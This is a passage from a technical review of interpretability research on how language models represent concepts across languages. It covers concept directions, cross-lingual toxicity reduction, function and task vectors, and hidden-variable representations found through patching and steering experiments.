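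The correction subtracts the average vector for language ℓ, applies a rotation R_ℓ, and adds the English average. The rotation is fitted by the method that Zhou and colleagues used between separate models. The correction was applied at up to three layers and tested on the other 750 claims. It closed 75% of the average gap between English and the other languages. In the small Llama model, the score for Arabic verdicts rose from 0.523 to 0.841, close to the English score of 0.857.

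Shifting the average alone produced 43% of the full gain, and rotation alone produced 74%. (The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.) If each vector were a shared part plus a fixed language part, z_C + z_ℓ, the shift would be enough to turn an Arabic vector into its English counterpart. The rotation's contribution suggests that languages can differ in the orientation of their concept directions, as in the earlier invented example where the Chinese vectors for BOOK and LEMON are rotated versions of the French ones.

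The rotation may not explain the whole improvement. In Mistral-7B, the correction raised the Portuguese score from 0.646 to 0.896, above the uncorrected English score of 0.834. Aligning Portuguese with English should raise it at most to about the English score. Ahmad and colleagues used labelled claims to choose the layers for each language, which may account for some of the extra gain. Mismatched pairs of claims gave worse results than correct pairs, so the correspondence between the languages matters. However, the researchers counted a control as passed if it scored below the full method, even if it produced part of the gain.

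A truth probe can transfer well to German even if the truth direction is rotated there, so good transfer does not establish that two languages have identical directions. A probe that is 30 degrees away from the best direction still captures 87% (the cosine of 30 degrees) of the distance between true and false statements. If the two groups are far apart, accuracy may drop by only a few points.

Directions for negation transfer well across languages in some models. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) tested whether one direction extracted from English could switch sentences between affirmative and negative in four languages, including English. Adding the direction succeeded in 48–100% of cases and removing it in 77–99%, depending on the model and language. In two Gemma-3 models and Qwen3.5-9B, the success rates in the other three languages were 93–100% for addition and 88–99% for removal.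 These interventions are better evidence that a model uses a shared direction than the German probe results are, but they concern negation rather than truth.

### Reducing toxicity by training in English

If several languages depend on the same internal components, training a model in one language should change its behaviour in the others. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested this with Direct Preference Optimization, a training method that makes a model favour the better of two answers. They used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations for each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages:

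| Model | Share of parameters trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | all | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | all | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | under 2% | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | under 2% | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | under 2% | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 (8B) | under 2% | 56.8% | 23.2% |

Li and colleagues attribute the smaller reductions in toxicity in the larger models to having trained only a small share of their parameters. BLOOM 1.7B also remained more toxic when they trained it this way. Every model's continuations became somewhat less fluent, and those of the larger Llama and Aya models also became less varied.

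The proposed mechanism lies in the feedforward networks. A feedforward network computes roughly

Σ σ(kⱼ · x) wⱼ

For each neuron j, the *key vector* kⱼ determines how strongly the neuron responds to the input x. The function σ turns the dot product of kⱼ and x into an activation, which scales the *value vector* wⱼ that the neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron's key could therefore respond to similar content in several languages, and its value could promote similar words in several languages. Li and colleagues call this combination *dual multilinguality*.

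They searched for such neurons in mGPT by training a toxicity probe on English comments and selecting the 100 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Many of the 36 promoted words on one theme in several languages and were also active on toxic prompts in many of the other languages. After the English training, their activations fell in all 17 languages.

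Li and colleagues then lowered the activations of these 36 neurons without any training. The average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032, so suppressing a few neurons chosen with English data can reduce toxicity in many languages. The training may also reduce toxicity in other ways, since it changed other parts of the model too.

It is also unclear whether these neurons, though language-agnostic, represent toxicity separately from related concepts. Li and colleagues could not assign a theme to 16 of the 36. One neuron that they labelled as sexual content mostly promotes ordinary words for women and girls in languages such as Spanish, German, Russian and Greek, so suppressing it could also affect harmless text about women.

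English training reduced toxicity more in some languages than in others. To predict the size of the reduction, Li and colleagues measured how often they could match a toxic prompt's vector in another language to the vector of its English translation. The correlation between this matching accuracy and the reduction in toxicity was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 in the two BLOOM models, and 0.78 in Llama 2. In mGPT, matching accuracy therefore accounts for about half the variation between languages (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

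The correlation may partly reflect factors other than internal similarity. Romance and Germanic languages had the highest matching accuracy and the largest reductions, but they also share an alphabet and many words with English. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions and the least training text in mGPT. With only 17 languages, the effects of the amount of training text and similarity to English are difficult to separate. Earlier studies reviewed by Li and colleagues found that training models to refuse malicious requests transfers less well between languages.

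### Where transfer weakens

Distance between languages also weakens transfer when researchers only read a direction instead of changing it. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested probes for subject–verb agreement in 17 languages, using the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B. The correlation between grammatical distance and the accuracy of a transferred probe was −0.66, so distance accounted for a little under half of the variation in accuracy. In four languages, even the probe trained on that language did no better than chance. A failed transfer to one of these four is weak evidence about whether the language shares a direction with the others, because the method found no usable direction in that language.

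How well a direction transfers also depends on the language used to find it. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-1B, grammaticality probes trained on English transferred better than those trained on other languages. The paper interprets this as a sign that English dominates the representation space. As with the steering vectors of Schut and colleagues, English may instead provide a cleaner estimate of a neutral direction.

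In nine models and 30 languages, *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) found that the vectors of languages with little training data tend to lie closer together in angle. Differences along even a perfectly shared direction would then be smaller in these languages. Amharic did not fit the pattern, so the amount of data is not the only factor.

Steering towards figurative language works across languages, but unevenly. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applied directions from one language while models wrote in another. Over 408 comparisons, the average rate of the intended kind of figurative language rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. When models wrote in English, Spanish or German, directions from other languages often worked as well as the language's own, but they did consistently worse in Bengali and generally worse in Chinese and Italian.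 Italian is closely related to Spanish, so distance from the source languages probably doesn't fully explain the differences.

Some grammatical concepts don't exist in every language. Boguraev and colleagues left Chinese out of the number test because it has no grammatical number, and Brinkmann and colleagues left Turkish out of the gender test because it has no grammatical gender. Average transfer scores therefore describe only the languages that have the concept. Languages that share a concept may still divide it differently. Finnish has many more grammatical cases than German, and a noun can be masculine in one language and feminine in another. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that a shared representation could introduce bias when languages attach different meanings to the same grammatical category.

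The toxicity results have a similar gap. Some of Li and colleagues' test prompts were written to provoke insults specific to one culture, but they did not separately measure how much English training reduced those insults. Their automatic toxicity scorer covered only languages with moderate or large amounts of data, which excludes many languages where transfer is likely to be weakest.

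## Vectors that carry a task from one prompt to another

The directions for grammar, truth and toxicity each correspond to a property of a text. In 2023, two research groups independently found task vectors, which made a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in its prompt.

### A task vector from a prompt about another word

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two stages. The model first condenses the examples S into a vector θ that does not depend on the question. It then applies θ to the question x without going back to the examples:

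T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

Here T is the whole model, A is the part that condenses the examples, and f is the part that answers the question. In an ordinary run, every layer can use both the examples and the question, so Hendel and colleagues had to separate the stages themselves. Suppose the examples are "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", and the question is "Corn →". Their procedure had three steps:

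1. They replaced "Corn" with a dummy word such as "Plum", ran the model on the examples, and saved the vector at the final arrow after layer L.
2. They ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the vector at the arrow after layer L with the saved one.
3. They let the remaining layers finish and checked whether the answer was "Yellow".

The saved vector comes from a run that did not contain "Corn", so it cannot carry the answer to "Corn". The later layers have to combine the vector with the new word, whereas the late-layer vectors that Dumas and colleagues copied already contained the source prompt's answer. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) includes this combining step in its definition of a task vector. It also counts a task vector as successfully formed only if accuracy with the vector is close to accuracy with examples and higher than accuracy with neither the vector nor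 examples.

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They chose L on separate data, and the best layer was always in the middle of the model. The inserted vectors preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. With neither examples nor a vector, the models reached only 10–20%. The results for LLaMA 13B show how much this varied between tasks:

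| Task | No examples, no vector | Task vector | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| English to French | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| previous letter of the alphabet | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

In the smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, accuracy depended heavily on the direction of translation. The Spanish-to-English vector gave an accuracy of 0.76, close to the 0.82 with examples. The English-to-Spanish vector gave only 0.26, far below the 0.76 with examples. One possible reason is that English is the model's default output language, so a vector for translating into English does not need to specify the output language.

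Hendel and colleagues also found that the later layers relied mainly on the vector, even when the examples were available. They left the examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from prompts that turned verbs into "-ing" forms, the model wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the model followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

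### Function vectors built from attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified the attention heads that supply such a vector. They began by averaging the final-token vector over many antonym prompts. Adding this average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, produced correct antonyms for 24.3% of words in prompts without examples. They then built a more effective vector in five steps:

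1. For each head and each task, they averaged the head's output at the final token over prompts that demonstrate the task.
2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answer.
4. They ranked the heads by their average effect over all tasks and kept the highest, which in GPT-J meant 10 heads out of 448.
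5. They added up the average outputs of these heads for one task.

If ā is the average output of head j in layer ℓ for task t, and 𝒜 is the set of chosen heads, the sum is

v_t = Σ_(ℓ,j)∈𝒜 ā_ℓj^t

Todd and colleagues call v_t a *function vector*. The heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. To use the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the final token, about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation:

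| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when it had ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector preserves.

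The vectors also worked in prompts that looked quite different. In 20 other layouts with no examples, they raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. Todd and colleagues also added the antonym vector to ordinary sentences, such as one that begins "When I think of the word" and leaves the model to complete what the word usually means. The completions contained the right antonym 67.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% without the vector.

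A vector that cannot contain the answer might still make the right kind of answer more likely. When Todd and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector for capitals, the top words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". To test whether favouring such words is enough to produce the vector's effect, they constructed new vectors that matched the relative probabilities of the 100 highest-ranked words. For capitals, the new vector reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original. Accuracy fell to 4.8% on both antonyms (from 48.2%) and English-to-French translation (from 44.7%). A list of likely answers may therefore explain much of the effect for capitals but very little for translation.

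Function vectors lost most of their effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers. This suggests that a function vector selects an operation that later layers carry out.

Some function vectors can also be combined by addition. Todd and colleagues formed a vector for naming the capital of the *last* country in a list from three others:

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

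In GPT-J, this sum gave the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 32% for a prompt with ten examples and 15% for a function vector taken directly from such prompts. But the same arithmetic for translating the last word into French gave the right answer only 6% of the time, compared with 45% for a prompt with examples. Adding vectors therefore works for some tasks but not in general.

### Separate heads for the word and the output language

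Dumas and colleagues never obtained BOOK in Chinese by patching the final token, because the copied vector already specified Italian by the time it contained BOOK. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) separated the concept from the language at that position by copying the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the whole vector.

Researchers already knew that *induction heads* continue a repeated passage by finding the current token earlier in the text and promoting the token that came after it. This works for exact copying, but a translation may have a different number of tokens from the original, so Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy a whole word at once.

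Their test used multi-token words such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained a series of random tokens followed by the word, and then began to repeat the sequence. The researchers took one head's output at the position just before the word was due to reappear, copied it into a run whose first half was different, and measured whether this made "ax", the token after next, more likely. A head that copies one token at a time would have little effect on "ax", so they called the heads that passed this test *concept induction heads*. To find *token induction heads*, they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the effect on the very next token. Few heads ranked highly in both tests.

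Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group by replacing its outputs with averages over unrelated text. The prompts listed ten words and began a parallel list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama 2 7B, the two groups had different effects:

| Heads disabled | Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Copies of English words | Copies of random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| concept induction heads | accuracy falls | little change | little change |
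| token induction heads | little change | little change | copying fails |

The model could still copy English words after either intervention because it can copy them by meaning or token by token. When the researchers disabled 32 token heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead.

The division was less clear in other models. In OLMo-2 7B, disabling the concept heads also damaged the copying of random tokens, and in Pythia 6.9B, disabling the token heads also damaged translation. Pythia was trained on far less text than the other models, so Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of head may not have fully separated. The division was also weaker for words that consist of a single token.

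Finally, they copied head outputs at the final token from one translation prompt into another. They did this once for the concept heads and once for the heads that rank highest by the method of Todd and colleagues:

| Heads copied | Source prompt | Target prompt | Answer in Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| concept induction heads | Spanish to Italian | Japanese to Chinese | the source prompt's word, in Chinese |
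| function vector heads | French to English | German to Russian | the target prompt's word, in English |

Researchers can thus control the word and the output language independently at a single token position. This does not establish that the two occupy perpendicular subspaces, since separate heads can write to overlapping directions. The concept heads had the strongest effect when the researchers copied 80 of the model's 1,024 heads.

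The two groups of heads partly overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score also had the highest function vector score. The function vector heads may carry the operation of translating as well as the output language. Copying these heads could not reveal whether they do, because both prompts asked for a translation.

### Translation vectors and other output languages

If function vectors do carry that operation, a vector for translating into French should also help with translation into other languages. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) took vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish prompts in three models with two to three billion parameters. For 120 English words, they added each vector to prompts without examples and tracked the rank of the correct translation in ten languages.

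All three vectors raised the correct translations in all ten languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. Of the ten heads ranked most important for each direction of translation, eight were the same across all directions tested in Gemma-2-2B, seven in Llama-3.2-3B and six in Tiny Aya. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) likewise reports that the most influential heads for translation are largely the same across language pairs.

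Laiyk and colleagues also removed the residual stream's component along the vector's direction. Correct translations then ranked lower, both in the language the vector came from and in others. Accuracy on general tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than three percentage points. Among the abilities they tested, the direction therefore seems to matter mainly for translation.

Rank is a lenient measure, as Laiyk and colleagues acknowledge. A word can rise from 10,000th to 5,000th place and still be far from being the model's answer. The gains in probability were also sometimes very uneven across languages. For "password" in Llama-3.2-3B, the Spanish translation gained 0.214, while the Chinese and Japanese translations gained about 0.005 each. This would fit a vector that combines a general instruction to translate with a preference for some output languages, and so would the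 patching results of Feucht and colleagues.

All the input words were English, so the experiment varied only the output language. Applying a vector from French-to-German prompts to Chinese words would be a stricter test of whether the translation task is language-independent.

### A task vector from prompts in another language

The link to research on language-agnostic concepts would be more direct if a vector built from examples in one language made the model perform the same task on text in another. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, using English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian sentences labelled for six emotions, such as joy and fear. They used an unrelated task to select the attention heads, built a vector from five-example prompts in one language, and added it to prompts without examples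 in each of the others.

In the harder version of the test, the list of possible labels also contained distractors such as colours and nations. Without a vector, Qwen3-8B almost always failed, with an F1 score of at most 8 out of 100 in any language. (F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of right labels that the model finds.) The vectors raised the scores considerably, whatever language they came from:

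| Language of the sentences | Vector from the same language | Vectors from the other four languages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 48.6 | 45.4–50.2 |
| German | 35.6 | 36.2–39.2 |
| Chinese | 42.2 | 40.7–42.7 |
| Spanish | 54.0 | 49.4–53.9 |
| Russian | 64.6 | 57.8–60.3 |

For German sentences, the vectors from all four other languages did slightly better than the German one. Russian was the only language whose own vector did clearly better than the others. The vectors are therefore language-agnostic in the functional sense that a vector from one language still works in another.

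It is less clear how much of the task the vectors carry. A vector that only made emotion words more likely than colours and nations would remove many of the errors in this test. Xue and colleagues also scored only the first token of each answer. In one of their examples, the model without a vector began a sentence with "The man", and the vector made it give a label straight away. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a change in the form of the answer rather than better recognition of emotions. The gains were smaller but still large when the prompt contained no distractors. For example, the score for English sentences rose from 36.4 to between 50.5 and 54.4, compared with 66.6 for a prompt with five English examples.

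Xue and colleagues also report that the vectors from different languages point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.94–0.96 in Qwen and 0.85–0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. These similarities alone are weak evidence of a shared task, because a head's average output may contain a large component that is the same for every prompt, which would raise the similarity between any two function vectors. Comparing these vectors with those for other tasks would show how much of the similarity is specific to emotions. Hendel and colleagues compared their own vectors this way and found that those for the same task were closer together than those for different tasks.

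### Examples and instructions

A prompt can also specify a task with an instruction, such as "Translate this word into French". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions and compared them with vectors from examples. The two methods selected different heads, with some overlap, and adding both vectors had benefits that adding either one alone did not. They conclude that the two kinds of prompt do not produce a common task representation.

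The vectors transfer between layouts of the same examples, and to some extent between languages, but a model may represent a task differently when it reads a description instead of examples. Different heads could in principle write the same direction to the residual stream, so a difference in heads alone would not show that the representations differ. The complementary benefits are better evidence, because combining two copies of the same information should help less.

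### Mappings that one vector cannot carry

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, and so acts like a single blended example. This would limit the mappings it can convey. Consider a simplified linear model that answers a question q from examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) by computing

answer = Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · q)

Suppose the task is to swap two items, (1, 0) and (0, 1). With both examples, (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0), the formula gives the right answer to either question. Adding the examples together gives a single example, (1, 1) → (1, 1). With that example, the formula's answer to the question (1, 0) is (1, 1), which is a tie between the two items. No other single example would work either, because its answers would always be multiples of the same vector y.

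The paper reports that a single task vector is also not enough for language models to perform two-way mappings, which require turning each form of a pair into the other.

The limit is less strict in practice than in the linear model. Ordinary upper-casing also maps many inputs to many outputs, yet a single vector achieved an accuracy of 0.94 in LLaMA 13B. The later layers presumably already contain this operation, so the vector only has to select it. The limit is more likely to matter when the model has to assemble a mapping from the examples or choose between operations for each input. Xue and colleagues also found that inserting vectors at only one or two layers gave limited gains in labelling emotions, while inserting them at more layers worked much better.

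### Recognizing a known task and learning a new one

Translation and capitals are common in training text, so a model could perform these tasks by recognizing them. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, examined how this differs from learning a new task. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial data whose hidden tasks they controlled. In one experiment, each sequence consisted of rolls of a biased six-sided die from a fixed training set, and the model had to infer which die it was to predict the next roll.

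Yan and colleagues define the task vector θₖ of die k as the average internal vector for long sequences from that die, minus the average over all dice. They found that the vector h after t rolls is approximately

h ≈ μ + Σ βₖ θₖ + ν

where μ is the overall average at that position and ν depends only on the latest roll. The weights βₖ are non-negative, add up to 1, and approximate the probability of each die given the rolls so far. For example, suppose that die A shows a six half the time, die B shows it one time in six, and both are equally likely at the start. After one six, the probability of die A is 0.75, and after two it is 0.9. The weight on die A's task vector should rise in the same way.

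This method works only for dice from the training set. For a new die, the model has to estimate the probabilities from how often each face has appeared. Yan and colleagues found that models could do this only if their training had included enough different dice. The relevant information then lay in a subspace nearly perpendicular to the one the task vectors span.

They also proved that an accurate model must leave the task-vector subspace if the correct predictions can vary in many more independent ways than the subspace has dimensions. For example, the task vectors of three training dice span at most a plane, while the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five independent ways. The proof does not require the new subspace to be perpendicular to the old one. The angle is also weak evidence by itself, because unrelated directions are often nearly perpendicular in this model's 128 dimensions.

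Task vectors did not form in another experiment, in which the hidden task was a string of balanced brackets scattered among random tokens. A model needs the whole history of brackets to predict the next one, and the internal vector did not settle into a stable sum of a task part and a token part. Such a task vector therefore exists only when the model can summarize its context compactly.

Most of this evidence comes from small models and artificial data, although Yan and colleagues report that task representations are also concentrated in the middle layers of 12 pretrained language models. If large models have the same two modes, vectors for familiar tasks may be a poor guide to how a model represents an unfamiliar task, such as adding an unusual number to its input. A subspace estimated from familiar tasks could miss the directions the model uses to learn a new task.

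## Hidden concepts and numbers inferred from examples

In most of the tasks that Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues studied, each example shows both items in a single relation, such as a country and its capital. A prompt can also leave out an intermediate step or a quantity that the model has to work out. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden variables in a large pretrained model given puzzles that depend on an unnamed country, and in very small models trained on tasks that depend on an unstated number.

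### Puzzles with an unnamed country

A typical puzzle is "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and the right continuation is "Ottawa". Oshawa is in Canada and Ottawa is Canada's capital, but the prompt neither mentions Canada nor explains how the words in each pair are related. Hong and colleagues call the country the *bridge* between the source (Oshawa) and the target (Ottawa). Their sources were cities, universities and landmarks in more than 40 countries, and their targets were capitals and telephone calling codes.

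Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, needed more examples than it did for one-step puzzles, but its accuracy was high with 20.

A correct answer does not show how the model found it. The model might identify the country and then look up the capital, or it might go straight from Oshawa to Ottawa through an association learned in training. If it identifies the country first, its representation of that country should also work in a puzzle with a different kind of source and a different kind of target.

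Hong and colleagues tested this by patching. Suppose the source prompt pairs universities with calling codes and ends with "EPFL", a Swiss university, so the answer is 41. The target prompt pairs cities with capitals and ends with "Birmingham", so the answer is London. The experimenter copies the output of selected attention heads at the final token from the first run into the second. The answer then depends on what the copied output contributed:

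| Answer after the patch | What the copied output contributed |
|---|---|
| London | nothing that changed the answer |
| 41 | the finished answer to the source prompt |
| 44 (the British calling code) | the kind of answer |
| Bern | the country |

Bern is the wrong answer to both prompts, but it combines the country from the source prompt with the kind of answer the target prompt requires. Hong and colleagues therefore call it the *type-corrected* answer.

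To find the heads that matter, they measured how far each patch reduced the lead of the original answer. If Δ is the model's score for London minus its score for Bern, the measure is

(Δ before the patch − Δ after the patch) / Δ before the patch

If London leads by 8 before the patch and by 2 afterwards, the result is 0.75. A value above 1 means Bern has overtaken London. The measure can also rise because London falls while Bern stays the same, so the researchers also checked the rank of the type-corrected answer.

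Heads 30 and 31 in layer 24 had an especially strong effect. The researchers patched heads in pairs because of the way Gemma groups them. When they copied this pair's output from university-to-code prompts into city-to-capital prompts, the type-corrected capital reached the top ten at least 73% of the time and ranked first more than 40% of the time. Before the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

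The effect was somewhat weaker for other combinations with a capital as the answer:

| Copied from | Copied into | Heads | Type-corrected answer in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| university to code | city to capital | layer 24 pair | at least 73% |
| university to code | landmark to capital | layer 24 pair | about 69% |
| city to code | landmark to capital | layer 24 pair | about 66% |
| city to code | university to capital | layer 24 pair and a pair in layer 35 | about 64% |
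| landmark to code | university to capital | layer 24 pair and a pair in layer 35 | about 59% |

Patches in the opposite direction, from capital prompts into calling-code prompts, also worked, but those results are harder to interpret because many calling codes begin with the same digit.

In some combinations, the patch worked better when the researchers multiplied the copied output by a constant, usually about 2. With a constant of 4, the improvement often levelled off or reversed. The copied signal therefore seems to point in a useful direction but is not always strong enough to override the rest of the target run.

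### What the heads contribute

The copied output might already contain the word "Bern", even though the source prompt asks for a calling code. Hong and colleagues checked unpatched runs and found that the model gave almost no probability to the capital when the prompt asked for a code. This check covers only the model's final output, so an intermediate vector could still contain the capital. Patching worked in both directions, which is better evidence against this possibility, because an output that can lead to either a capital or a calling code is more likely to represent the country than either answer.

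The results do not show where the model infers that EPFL is in Switzerland. Earlier layers may have identified the country at the last token of "EPFL", and the head in layer 24 may only pass it on. Hong and colleagues describe these heads as "resolving" the bridge, but the patch shows only that their output supplies it to the final token.

In a smaller set of puzzles about 36 companies, the prompt might pair products with founders or founders with headquarters cities, without naming the company. The six pairs of heads with the strongest effects, 0.8% of the total, included both pairs from the country puzzles. The two shared pairs therefore appear to carry whichever intermediate entity the puzzle requires, whether a country or a company.

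Hong and colleagues also compared the outputs of the layer 24 pair directly. They used 120 prompts in which the last source was in either Italy or Spain, covering every combination of source and target type. Outputs for the same country were similar regardless of type, and outputs for different countries were less similar. The outputs are disentangled in the weaker sense that they cluster by country, and the plot covers only two countries.

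The patch comes closer to independent control, because whenever Bern becomes the top answer, the country has changed but the kind of answer has not. But the tests covered only a few kinds of answer, and a patch may have effects that the experimenter does not measure. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that steering one feature often affects many concepts, even in idealized settings. It concludes that even when two features operate in separate spaces, each may affect more than one concept.

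A different set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, responded to the kind of answer. To find them, Hong and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same sources but different targets, such as landmarks paired with capitals in one prompt and with calling codes in the other. The outputs of these heads clustered by the kind of answer and varied little with the country. They stayed similar when the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the examples showed only whether the answer should be a capital or a code.

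These patches are weaker evidence of independence than the country patches. Both prompts lead to the same country, so the answer would be the same even if a copied output also carried the country. A stricter test would be to copy these heads' outputs from a prompt about Switzerland into one about Britain and check whether the answer changes from London to 44.

### More examples and a smaller model

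The layer 24 pair had much less influence when the prompt contained few examples. With 20 examples, the type-corrected capital ranked tenth or better in over 70% of university-to-city trials. With two examples, it ranked only around 1,000th or better in the same share of trials.

The clustering by country weakened less. Outputs for Italy and Spain already differed noticeably with very few examples, and more examples made the two groups more distinct. The model therefore seems to represent the country before it has enough evidence to use that representation. This fits the distinction Lee and colleagues draw between forming a representation and using it. Two examples may not be enough for the model to infer that the answer should be a capital, so even a perfect representation of Switzerland would not lead reliably to Bern.

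Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model of the same family, had a weaker version of the mechanism. A few of its heads affected the type-corrected answer, but less strongly, and their outputs clustered less clearly by country. With 20 examples, its accuracy varied widely:

| Source | Capital | Calling code |
|---|---|---|
| city | 72% | 48% |
| university | 26% | 58% |
| landmark | 67% | 23% |

Hong and colleagues suggest that the noisier representation of the bridge explains the lower accuracy, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the same sources gave very different results with different targets. The model found the calling code for 58% of the universities, which requires identifying the country, but the capital for only 26%. For landmarks, it found the capital more often than the calling code. Some of the failures must therefore arise after the model has identified the country, or because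 it has difficulty working out what the examples have in common. Two models are too few to establish a trend with model size.

### A number represented as a position on a line

Many hidden variables are quantities, unlike a country, which is one of a list of separate possibilities. The simplest family of tasks with a hidden quantity is *add-k*, in which every answer equals the question plus a fixed number k. In the prompt "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," k is 4 and the answer is 6.

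Hong and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer and 128-dimensional vectors on this task alone. The models treated each integer from 0 to 99 as a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The offsets k were 1, 4, 7 and so on, and each model learned 4, 8 or 16 of them.

Linear probes could identify k from the output of the second layer's attention step, and the answer from the output of the feedforward network that follows. The researchers therefore defined the task vector for each k as the average attention output at the last position over 200 sequences.

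They then applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. With 4, 8 or 16 offsets, the first direction accounted for more than 99.9% of the variance between the task vectors, which lay almost exactly on a line in order of k. Averaging removes most of the variation between sequences with the same offset, so the 99.9% describes only differences between tasks, and the individual vectors may vary in more than one dimension.

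To test whether the model uses the line, Hong and colleagues mixed the task vectors t₁ and t_K of the smallest and largest offsets, k₁ and k_K:

t = (1 − β) t₁ + β t_K

Here β is a number between 0 and 1. They counted the steering as successful if the model then added the corresponding mixture of the two offsets, (1 − β)k₁ + βk_K. In a model with 16 offsets, for example, k₁ is 1 and k_K is 46. With β = 1/3, the target is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 46 = 16, so the model should answer 36 when given 20.

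The target answer was usually the model's first choice and was among the top three nearly 100% of the time. This is a stronger result than finding the vectors in the right order on a line. Suppose that the position of k on the line were proportional to k². The midpoint between k = 1 and k = 5 would then be at 13, which corresponds to an offset of about 3.6 instead of 3. The formula works exactly only if the vectors have the form

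t(k) = a + k d

where a is a fixed vector and d is a fixed direction. Equal steps in k then produce equal steps along the line. The direction d is a concept direction for the size of the offset, and the causal evidence for it comes from the steering.

The offsets used to train this model included 16. Offsets missing from training, such as 17, would be a stricter test of whether the positions between two task vectors are also meaningful. In the weekday experiments of Gupta and colleagues, the positions between two days did not seem meaningful, so these may not be either.

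### When one number takes several dimensions

The task vectors no longer formed a line when Hong and colleagues trained a model on 32 offsets spaced 1 apart. Two components explained only 84.48% of the variance, and three explained 96.1%. The vectors formed a shape like a small helix, with odd and even offsets on separate arcs. The model's accuracy was about 90%, compared with nearly 100% for the models trained on fewer offsets.

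The cause is unclear because both the number of offsets and their spacing had changed. But the hidden variable was still a single whole number, so the number of parameters that distinguish the tasks does not determine how many dimensions a model uses to represent them.

The same mismatch appeared in the second family of tasks, in which a model receives a sequence of points on a circle and predicts the next one. All the circles have the same centre, and the radius, between 1 and 4, defines the task. The starting point, direction of travel and step sizes vary between sequences. Hong and colleagues trained models on 16, 32 or 64 radii and extracted task vectors for 24 evenly spaced radii. The vectors lay along a smooth curve, in order of radius, and needed two components. A third family used rectangles with two variable side lengths:

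| Task family | Parameters that define the task | Components | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| add-k, 4, 8 or 16 offsets | 1 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| add-k, 32 offsets | 1 | 3 | 96.1% |
| circles, 16 radii | 1 | 2 | 97.05% |
| circles, 32 radii | 1 | 2 | 96.44% |
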